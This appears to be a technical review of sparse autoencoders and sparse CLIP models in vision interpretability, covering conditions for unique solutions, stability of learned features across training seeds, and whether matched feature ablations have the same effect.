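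The paper's method controls sparsity by capping the number that multiplies the similarities in CLIP's loss. A lower cap leaves fewer units active, though the paper has no full explanation for this. The two final models were trained on 2.2 billion image–caption pairs, and the table compares them with a dense CLIP.

| Test (%) | Dense | 0.66% of units active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
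| Average of six general image sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Average of six fine-grained image sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying marked objects | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity lowers performance only a little in classification but more in retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several. The wider layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters.

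Clarity measures a unit's interpretability without class labels, as the average similarity between the images that activate it, computed with OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, compared with 0.519 for a public sparse autoencoder and 0.485 for the data set as a whole. But that autoencoder was built on a smaller CLIP model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Clarity may also be too low for units that respond to a shared texture, because images of different objects with that texture, such as a cage and a keyboard, may not have high CLIP similarity.

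Most units respond to both images and text, so Qin and colleagues can name a unit by finding which of 98,619 words activate it most. They found units for dogs, cats and David Beckham, among others. A unit's meaning can change during training. The Beckham unit first responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling.

To test whether such units affect behaviour, they connected the sparser model to the language model Llama 3.1 8B through a small adapter network. They then changed the units' values before the adapter and asked Llama what was in the picture. When the picture showed a dog, raising the "cat" units and setting the "dog" units to zero made Llama answer that it showed a cat.

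They repeated this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, suppressing the units for the true label and raising those for a random other label. The more units they changed, the more the answers moved from the true label towards the new one. But strong edits to many units often produced abnormally long and irrelevant answers. Setting one or two units to 2.0 gave the best balance between changing the label and keeping the answers normal. Like the edits to feather features by Stevens and colleagues, these edits provide causal evidence for the chosen units, but they don't require the units to be identifiable. Wang and colleagues extend the matrix factorisation to image–caption pairs, but prove uniqueness only for pairs of views that share one encoder.

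## When do sparse autoencoders have a unique solution?

Non-negativity and importance weights have to be part of a model's training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the representations of a finished model, so researchers can apply it to CLIP or DINOv2 without retraining them. For a representation y with n units, it computes a sparse code ẑ and a reconstruction ŷ:

ẑ = σ(W(y − b)) and ŷ = Dẑ + b.

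The encoder matrix W gives each of m features a score. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, the columns of D are the atoms, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts W, D and b by gradient descent to minimise the average of ‖y − ŷ‖². The variants differ mainly in σ:

| Variant | Scores that σ keeps |
|---|---|
| ReLU | all positive scores |
| TopK | the k largest scores |
| AbsTopK | the k scores largest in absolute value, with their signs |
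| JumpReLU | scores above a learned threshold |
| BiJumpReLU | scores above a positive or below a negative learned threshold |

With k = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.7, TopK gives (0.9, 0.4, 0) and AbsTopK gives (0.9, 0, −0.7). These two variants fix the number of active features, so they need no sparsity penalty. The other variants usually add a penalty such as λ‖ẑ‖₁.

### One step instead of a search

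Classical dictionary learning searches for a sparse code for each input, for example with matching pursuit. An SAE's encoder estimates the code with one matrix multiplication followed by σ, which makes it fast enough for very large data sets. Nelson and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on 512 million activations of a small language model in about four hours.

The encoder can return the wrong code even when the dictionary is right. For example, an encoder could score each of the three atoms at 120 degrees in a plane by its inner product with y. If only the first factor is active, with strength 1, the scores are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and a ReLU returns the correct code (1, 0, 0). If the true code is (1, 0.8, 0), the scores are (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) and the ReLU returns (0.6, 0.3, 0), because each active atom lowers the other's score. Orthogonal matching pursuit restricted to positive values would recover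 1 and 0.8.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

This effect is central to the analysis by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that y = Az, where the factors are independent and never negative, and each is zero with probability S. Their SAE has no offset, its decoder is the transpose of its encoder, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. They argue that if the atoms that share units form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the encoder Aᵀ is optimal, up to the order of the features and any unused ones. The recovered code is then

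ẑ = ReLU(AᵀAz).

The off-diagonal entries of AᵀA are the inner products between atoms, and they cause the interference. In one of the paper's examples, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second factor shrinks from 1 to 0.2, so the strongest feature no longer corresponds to the strongest factor. In another example, with atoms 120 degrees apart, (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.3, 0, 0), and two factors vanish.

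The autoencoder causes only part of the failure. In the first example, y is (0.5, 0.2), which contains only the difference between the two opposite factors, so no method could recover both. In the second, the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same y as the true code, and a search for the sparsest non-negative code would return it. The SAE loses one more factor than this search would because its encoder has only one step.

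If S is close to 1, nearly every image with an active factor has only one, so interference disappears. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, all the wrong scores are zero or negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Cui and colleagues prove that Aᵀ is optimal in this limit. They also claim that it is the only optimum, up to order, when there are as many features as factors.

The required sparsity is extreme. If 100 factors are each independently active in 1% of images, 42% of the images with any active factor have at least two. The condition on the atoms is also restrictive, because at most 2n vectors in n dimensions can have no positive inner products with each other. With 768 units, the limit is 1,536 atoms. The paper's simulations use 200 factors with 20 units, where the limit is 40.

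The uniqueness claim also has exceptions. Suppose four factors have the atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating all four features by 45 degrees gives another perfect SAE. Each opposite pair of features still reconstructs the coordinate along its axis exactly, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any t. The rotated SAE uses two features for every active factor, but the loss does not penalize the number of active features. A TopK rule with k = 1 would exclude this solution.

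Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the loss when factors are less sparse. Let e = z − ẑ be the error in the code. With the encoder Aᵀ, the SAE's reconstruction error is ‖Ae‖², while the error we care about is ‖e‖². In the example with opposite atoms, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖e‖² is 1.28 but ‖Ae‖² is zero. The reweighted loss multiplies the error in each unit of y by its own weight, with larger weights for units that seem monosemantic. This can reduce the influence of units with a lot of interference. But if Ae is zero, the weighted error is zero whatever the weights, so reweighting can't correct errors like this one.

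In simulations, reweighting recovered the true factors better when many were active at once. To test this on images, Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 with non-negative contrastive learning, then an SAE with 16,384 features, 16 of them active at a time. They weighted each unit by its semantic consistency, and the SAE's features became more consistent too. This is weak evidence of better recovery, since the weights and the test both favour features that match classes.

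### Same dictionary, different codes

Nelson and colleagues ask only whether two training runs agree, without assuming true factors. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if a single reordering of the features, with sign changes where necessary, approximately aligns both the dictionaries and the codes of any two runs.

Agreement between the dictionaries isn't enough. Suppose k = 2 and both runs learn the atoms

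d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5 and d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The vector (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, and it also equals 0.745·d₃ + 0.745·d₄. One encoder may use the first pair and the other encoder the second. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly from the same dictionary, yet they share no active features. Nelson and colleagues extend this construction to any k of at least 2, provided there are at least k units and k + 2 atoms. Their theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and the proof uses an artificial one whose atoms all lie in a space of k dimensions. The extent to which trained dictionaries have the same problem has to be measured.

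The classical restricted isometry property would rule the problem out, but it covers every set of active atoms, which is far too many to check. The approximate version covers only sets that occur in the data. Take two inputs and let S contain every atom active in either of them. The dictionary satisfies approximate restricted isometry at level δ if, for almost all such pairs, ‖Dv‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖v‖² and (1 + δ)‖v‖² for every code v that uses only atoms in S. If S contains just two atoms, each of length 1, the smallest possible δ is the absolute value of their inner product. If S contains d₁ to d₄, δ must be at least 1, because four vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so Dv = 0 for some non-zero v.

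### The near-identifiability theorem

The theorem compares two SAEs with atoms of length 1. Its main assumptions are:

- Both dictionaries satisfy approximate restricted isometry with δ below 1.
- For every atom, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that atom in common.
- Among inputs with the same active set, the codes vary in all k directions. More exactly, they fill some region with positive volume.
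- The inputs have bounded length, and the reconstruction error is below a limit ε for every input.

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree up to order and sign, with an error that grows at most in proportion to ε. The argument is an approximate version of Hillar and Sommer's, which matches the subspaces of the two dictionaries and finds the atoms where those subspaces intersect. Nelson and colleagues at first also required that any two atoms occur in separate active sets and that each code be the least-squares fit for its active set, but they later found that these bounds need neither condition.

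They found this while checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, after a conference had accepted the paper. The check also showed that the original assumption about varied codes was too weak, because the proof needs k varied inputs that share an active set in the second SAE as well as in the first. Requiring positive volume fixes this. The paper proves by hand that this requirement guarantees the varied inputs, and the Lean proof doesn't cover that step.

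The limit on the error is very strict:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Here ζ measures how varied the codes are. For inputs of length 1 and k = 40, the limit is about 0.007 in the best case, with δ = 0 and ζ close to 1. The proof guarantees only a much smaller ζ, because it divides a volume by the number of possible active sets, which exceeds 10⁹⁶ for 4,096 atoms with 40 active.

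### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues change three parts of the TopK SAE. First, they replace TopK with AbsTopK, which allows features to be negative, so one atom can represent both directions of a factor such as horizontal position. TopK features can't be negative, so a TopK dictionary often contains both an atom and its near-opposite. This wastes capacity, and the two atoms can cancel each other, which violates restricted isometry.

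Second, they penalise overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S, the penalty is

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)².

For atoms of length 1, R is the sum of an atom's squared inner products with the other atoms in S, averaged over all atoms in S. Computing it for every pair of inputs would be too slow, so they use the 2k features with the largest absolute scores for a single input. These atoms tend to point in similar directions and are the most likely to interfere with each other. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R averages 0.103.

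Third, they let the encoder correct its first guess. Starting from ẑ⁽⁰⁾ = 0, it repeats

ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Mẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(y − b))

five times, where M is another learned matrix. To see how this can help, return to the atoms at 120 degrees and the true code (1, 0.8, 0), with a non-negative TopK rule instead of AbsTopK. If M = I − DᵀD, each step adds back the interference implied by the previous guess. The first guess is (0.6, 0.3, 0), the second is (0.75, 0.6, 0), and the fifth is (0.98, 0.77, 0).

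### Agreement between runs

To compare two runs, Nelson and colleagues match the atoms one to one by cosine similarity (the inner product of unit vectors). Dictionary cosine similarity is the average absolute similarity of the matched atoms. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, computed for each input using the same matching. If each run has 40 active features and 30 are active in both, the overlap is 30/50 = 0.60.

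The synthetic data come from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with positive and negative coefficients. The vision data are DINOv2 patch vectors from ImageNet-1k, also with 768 dimensions. All SAEs for DINOv2 have 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active. The regularised model combines AbsTopK with the penalty, and the multistep model adds the repeated encoder.

| Data | Model | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
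|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | Regularised | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | Multistep | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | Regularised | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | Multistep | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

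On the synthetic data, TopK is at a disadvantage because it would need 8,192 atoms to represent both directions of every factor. AbsTopK learns a fairly consistent dictionary, but its codes overlap by less than half. The encoder limits this overlap, since running orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionaries raises it to 0.914. The multistep encoder removes this limit. The penalty makes no difference on this data because random atoms already overlap little. With clustered atoms, the penalty raises the code overlap from 0.393 to 0.497, and the multistep encoder raises it further to 0.873.

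The results on DINOv2 are quite different. The penalty lowers R from 0.159 to 0.130, and code overlap rises to 0.585. Two runs share about 30 of 40 features, compared with 27 for TopK. With the multistep encoder they share only about 21, even though it reconstructs the patches best, so lower reconstruction error doesn't imply more agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and add that 4,096 atoms may also be too few to represent the data.

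Matching pursuit doesn't help on DINOv2 either. With the regularised dictionaries, it gives an overlap of 0.386, well below that of the SAE's own encoder. A simple encoder may give consistent codes across runs partly because it can produce few different codes, so consistency doesn't show that those codes are the best ones.

The benefit of the penalty is modest and may not be general. On the language model Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered code overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. The reported results don't include how much the scores vary between pairs of runs. The theorem can't explain the gain on DINOv2, where the typical error has a length of 0.44 to 0.49, over 60 times the best-case limit. On random synthetic atoms, the multistep model's error of about 0.03 also exceeds the limit, yet its runs agree almost perfectly, so staying within the limit is far from necessary for agreement.

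### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, start from the classical coherence condition for unique k-sparse codes, written as a limit on the largest overlap μ between two atoms:

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

Later layers, such as a linear readout, can compensate for any invertible linear map of the representation, but such a map can change the angles between atoms. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the usual measure of overlap, the inner product dᵢᵀdⱼ, with dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ, which these maps don't change. The classical proof still works if the atoms have length 1 under the new inner product.

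SAEs of the size used on DINOv2 cannot meet the strict condition. With k = 40, μ would have to be below 0.0127, but Welch's bound implies that 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions have a μ of at least 0.0325. Approximate restricted isometry is easier to satisfy because it does not apply to atoms that never occur in the same pair of inputs.

Hu and colleagues use a score called stability to measure how nearly a dictionary meets their condition. Stability is the largest share q for which the condition holds after excluding the 1 − q share of atom pairs that overlap most and the 1 − q share of inputs that are least sparse. It measures whether atoms are distinguishable, not whether two runs agree. A high score can still leave many pairs above the overlap limit, and even one pair of identical atoms would make some codes ambiguous. For example, the 221,000-atom dictionary they used for one language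 model has about 24 billion pairs, so a score of 0.99 could leave 240 million above the limit.

Their main theorem concerns SAEs with thresholds. For example, suppose atoms overlap by at most 0.1 and three factors are active, with strengths between 0.8 and 1. With a suitable encoder, an inactive atom scores at most 0.3 and an active one at least 0.6, so any threshold between these values selects the right atoms. A plain ReLU would also keep the small positive scores of inactive atoms. BiJumpReLU applies thresholding to negative scores as well.

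The theorem's additional claim that the reconstruction is exact holds only without interference. If two active atoms both have strength 1 and overlap by 0.1, each scores 1.1, and a threshold passes that value on unchanged. Even for the choice of active atoms, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

The only image models in the experiments are two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-9B. BiJumpReLU scored about 98.5% for stability on both, while TopK scored 29.7% and 41.6%. Much of the difference may come from the number of active features, which was fixed at 50 for TopK. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, lowering that number to 20 raised TopK's score from 39.3% to 84.9% but made reconstruction worse.

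### Which conditions can be checked?

Conditions on the learned dictionary and codes are at least partly testable, whereas conditions on the true factors are not.

| Condition | Can it be checked on a trained SAE? |
|---|---|
| Nearly all images have at most one active factor | No, the true factors are unknown |
| True atoms have no positive inner products | No, though more than 2n atoms would rule it out |
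| Weakest true coefficient exceeds the interference | No, it depends on the true atoms and codes |
| Coherence below 1/(2k − 1) | Yes, from the dictionary alone |
| Small reconstruction error on every input | Yes, on a sample of inputs |
| Approximate restricted isometry | Yes, on sampled pairs of inputs |
| Two active sets share only a given atom | Yes, by searching a sample for each atom |
| Codes with the same active set vary in all directions | Only indirectly |

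To check restricted isometry, one would compute the eigenvalues for many pairs of inputs and record the one furthest from 1. Nelson and colleagues instead report the average R. For a set of 80 atoms, an R of 0.130 is compatible with any δ from 0.36 to about 3.2, so it doesn't establish that δ is below 1.

The last condition is difficult because there are so many possible active sets that few patches are likely to share one. Nelson and colleagues argue that it should usually hold anyway. For a fixed active set, the standard encoder is linear, so the codes vary in k directions if the representations do and the encoder preserves that variation. With k = 40, similar patches would have to differ in at least 40 independent ways.

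## Do repeated training runs find the same visual features?

Most of the conditions for a unique solution are hard to verify on a trained SAE, so researchers usually train several SAEs and compare them. The runs use the same data and settings and differ only in the random seed, which may control the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both.

Two training runs can agree on individual atoms, on the subspaces that atoms span, or on how removing an atom changes the vision model's output, and one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. For example, if the first run has an atom for blue feathers, the second may have one that points in nearly the same direction. If it doesn't, some of its atoms may still span a subspace that contains the first run's atom. Even two atoms with the same direction may be active on different patches, in which case removing one changes the model's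 output differently from removing the other.

Most studies compare the atoms learned in different runs. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, much like the dictionary similarity score for the identifiable SAE. For TopK SAEs with 2,000 atoms trained on DINOv2, the average was 0.542, whereas unrelated random atoms would score at most about 0.15. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts return and the other half are replaced by new ones at right angles to them. But the average would also be 0.542 if every atom had turned by about 57 degrees, so it doesn't show on its own how many features return.

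### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, including in directions where no image's representation ever points. Fel and colleagues suspect that this freedom makes the dictionary sensitive to small changes in the data or the starting weights. In their archetypal SAE, each atom is a weighted average of the representations yᵢ in the training data:

dⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ, with wⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wⱼᵢ = 1.

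The atom then lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every yᵢ. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million patch vectors from ImageNet, too many to learn a weight for each. Fel and colleagues therefore group the vectors with k-means clustering and average over 32,000 cluster centres. The hull of the centres is smaller than the hull of the data, which limits what the SAE can reconstruct. A relaxed version adds a short learned correction to each atom, which can move it slightly outside the hull. Either version can use a standard encoder such as TopK.

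The table gives their results on DINOv2. R² here is the share of variance reconstructed, and coherence is the largest overlap between two atoms. Convex NMF is an older form of matrix factorisation that also builds its atoms from data points.

| Method | R² | Similarity between runs | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 | 0.560 |
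| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE reconstructs almost as well as TopK and appears far more stable. But its coherence is high, which means that at least two atoms are nearly parallel. An encoder could easily swap such atoms, and the similarity score would not show the swap because it is computed only from the dictionaries.

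### Collages of known objects

Fel and colleagues built the soft identifiability benchmark to test whether the features are correct as well as repeatable. It has twelve sets of 2,000 collages, each showing four different objects from a known, fixed collection, such as types of gems. A vision model turns each collage into a single vector, and the SAE learns from these vectors. The SAE's dictionary has as many atoms as the collection has objects, from 9 to 20.

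Each object's score is how accurately the best single feature, at its best threshold, detects whether the object is present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE averaged 0.948 and the relaxed version 0.945, compared with 0.814 for TopK, 0.809 for ICA and 0.768 for k-means. The results were similar on three other vision models.

The lower scores are worse than they look. With 20 objects in the collection, each one is missing from 80% of the collages, so a feature that is never active would score 0.80. With 9 objects, it would score 0.56. The score also allows two objects to share a feature. Even so, 0.948 is well above both of these baselines.

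The hull constraint helps here even though no collage shows a gem alone. Suppose a collage's vector is roughly the average of its four objects' vectors. If we average all collages with a ruby and subtract the average of all collages, the result points from the mean of the other gems towards the ruby. Averages of data points can therefore isolate an object, at least after we subtract the overall mean.

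### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the reported stability of archetypal SAEs comes mainly from how their dictionaries are initialized. The standard code starts each atom at one of the cluster centres. Every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training. Runs differ only in their initial encoder weights and data order. The TopK SAEs used for comparison start from a different random dictionary in each run.

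Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between runs whose features match at the end of training and runs whose features start out different and become more similar during training. Only this convergence is evidence that the data determine the features.

The paper's first control is an archetypal SAE without the hull constraint, and its second is an ordinary TopK SAE. Both start from the same cluster centres as the archetypal SAE. They turn out to be the same model, so their scores are identical. The vision data are DINOv2 patch vectors from photographs of rabbits, and the language data come from Pythia-160M. The similarities given here are one minus the distances in the paper.

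| Condition | Vision: similarity | Vision: R² | Language: similarity | Language: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

The shared initialization is enough to make TopK stable, and it barely reduces reconstruction quality on the vision data. Adding the hull constraint makes the runs less similar. The archetypal runs began with identical dictionaries and ended with a similarity of 0.757.

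This experiment doesn't show whether the constraint would bring together runs that start apart. Brzozowski and Chung tested that on the language model by giving archetypal SAEs random starting weights. The average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. Neither paper reports this test on a vision model, and the vision controls cover a single image class with one set of hyperparameters.

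Brzozowski and Chung also object to cosine similarity as the metric. It depends on angles measured from the origin, so vectors that share a large offset get a high score. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their mean is subtracted. For cluster centres from DINOv2, the average similarity between different centres was 0.298 before subtracting the mean of the data and −0.001 afterwards.

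Fel and colleagues write that they standardised every unit, which would remove the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library, so it is unclear whether the offset affected the published ImageNet scores. Even if it did, a bias of about 0.3 is too small to explain a similarity of 0.927 by itself, so the shared start is the more serious problem.

Starting every run from the same centres is a reasonable way to get a repeatable dictionary, but it makes agreement between runs poor evidence that the features belong to the vision model. This objection doesn't apply to the collage results, which measure recovery of known objects. A TopK SAE with the same starting centres would show how much of those results depends on the hull constraint, but neither paper reports one.

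### Searching for each code

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which has no learned encoder. For each input, ConSDL solves the L1 problem from classical sparse coding with non-negative codes, using 30 steps of the standard FISTA algorithm. It then keeps the same active atoms and refits their strengths without the L1 penalty, which corrects the shrinkage that L1 causes. Finally, it updates the dictionary, with a further penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

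This removes one source of disagreement between runs because the dictionary now determines the code, unless the L1 problem has several solutions or the algorithm stops early.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, with three seeds per setting. The seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. The table shows results for CLIP with 12,288 atoms, about 128 of them active at a time. Code correlation is the MCC between runs over matched features.

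| Method | Dictionary similarity | Code correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| TopK SAE | 0.558 | 0.499 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 |
| Identifiable SAE | 0.683 | 0.588 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 |

In an ablation in the same paper, ConSDL had a lower code correlation of 0.66 in nearly the same setting, which is still the highest in the table. Averaged over all four models, including the two language models, ConSDL had a dictionary similarity of 0.84 and a code correlation of 0.78, which are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAEs. Its dictionary similarity was only 1.9% above that of the best SAE.

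Choi and colleagues report reconstruction close to that of the SAEs. On CLIP, refitting the strengths raised R² from 0.87 to 0.92. They left archetypal SAEs out of the comparison because they couldn't get stable enough results from them in these settings.

The result seems to conflict with what Nelson and colleagues found on DINOv2, where a better encoder lowered code overlap. One possible reason is that their multistep encoder learned its correction steps, so two runs could learn different ones, whereas FISTA has no learned weights. Greedy matching pursuit did badly on codes in both studies.

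The tuning procedure gave ConSDL an advantage over the TopK methods. For ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, Choi and colleagues tested several penalty strengths near the target sparsity and picked the one with the highest product of dictionary similarity and share of usable atoms. The TopK methods have a fixed number of active features and weren't tuned this way. ReLU SAEs had the same advantage as ConSDL but still scored far below it on CLIP.

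Their ablation also shows how redundancy can inflate agreement. Removing the penalty on similar atoms raised dictionary similarity on CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicates among the 12,288 atoms from one to 5,564. A dictionary with many copies of a few common directions is easy to match, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without a count of duplicates.

About 9,000 ConSDL atoms on CLIP had a similarity above 0.7 across seeds, compared with 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. Some of the additional atoms split a broad concept into narrower ones. For instance, a ReLU atom for beer bottles corresponds to five ConSDL atoms, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

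Choi and colleagues used synthetic data with known atoms to check whether agreement between runs goes with correctness. Across 16 settings and all methods, dictionary similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. For codes, the correlation was 0.99. This supports using agreement as a rough guide to correctness when the true features are unknown, provided the runs start independently. However, ConSDL's agreement is lower on real models than on the synthetic data, where its recovery was almost perfect.

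### Aligning the encoder with the dictionary

Aligned training keeps the fast encoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the encoder row wᵢ of every feature to have an inner product of exactly 1 with its atom dᵢ. They do this by learning a free vector aᵢ and setting

wᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ·dᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²)·dᵢ.

For example, if aᵢ·dᵢ is 0.4 and dᵢ has length 1, the formula adds 0.6dᵢ to aᵢ. The method needs no extra penalty or setting to tune.

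All the evidence comes from language models. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned training improved the share of explained variance and the language model's recovered performance for ReLU SAEs at all tested dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. On Gemma, aligned TopK runs were also closer to each other than ordinary ones were throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung present the stability and reconstruction results as curves, without numerical scores, but they report that about 20% of features in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 atoms were never active and that aligned training reduced this almost to zero. Unused atoms may stay near their random starting directions, so having fewer could explain some of the gain in stability.

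Their explanation is that alignment removes a freedom to rotate, but alignment doesn't do this in general. In the earlier example with atoms along the two axes in both directions, turning all four features by 45 degrees gave a second perfect SAE. Each encoder row equals its atom in both solutions, so the inner product is 1 and both satisfy the constraint. Aligned training may make one solution easier to reach, but it doesn't make the solution unique.

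### What the missing atoms have in common

When a feature doesn't return in a second run, that run may have divided the same region differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, but only in language models. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5% of them.

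In GPT-2, the unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Because unstable features are rarely active, the comparison switched off four times as many of them, yet this still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less. The unstable features were concentrated in a subspace whose effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's, compared with 80% for stable features, and the subspace from one run was a good approximation to the subspace from another.

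This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, generated from 100 atoms, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an atom in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. As with the three atoms at 120 degrees, codes that use two or more atoms from the plane are not guaranteed to be unique.

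More training reduces the problem in language models but doesn't remove it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which also used only language models, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but on Gemma 2 2B only 2% of the features had a close match in the reference, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has seen enough data for its features to stabilise.

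Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features from smaller and larger random samples agree in the limit of infinite data. The proof assumes that the best solution is unique except for the order of its features, and that training finds it.

### Removing the same feature in two runs

People who edit vision models need to know whether matched features have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Li tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. For each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every sampled feature to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

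Li then removed a feature by subtracting its contribution, the code times the atom, from every patch vector at one layer. The later layers ran as usual, which gave a change δ in the model's output. Removing the matched feature instead gave a change δ′. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 held-out images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If δ′ has the same direction as δ but half its size, ε is exactly 0.25 and the pair just passes.

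| Setting | Atoms | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 58% |

The two cosines compare the features' atoms and their encoder rows. A pair needed both cosines above 0.7 to pass, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this threshold still failed. The controls show that pairs very rarely pass by chance. Li found no passing pairs when the second SAE had random atoms or when the matches were shuffled, and one when the second SAE was trained on random Gaussian vectors.

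Dictionary size probably matters too. Li developed the test on SAEs with 6,144 atoms, trained on layer 11 of DINOv2. In that setting, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. Li trained all the SAEs on only 4,000 images, or about a million patch vectors. Larger training sets might raise these shares if the effect of data in language models carries over to vision models.

The error can also be computed at the edited layer, without running the rest of the model. For atoms of length 1 it equals

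1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the atoms, ρ the cosine between the two features' codes across patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that the atoms are identical and the features equally strong, so c and r are 1. If ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4 and the pair fails because the features are active on somewhat different patches. This cheaper test wrongly predicted the result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It isn't a full substitute, since one pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

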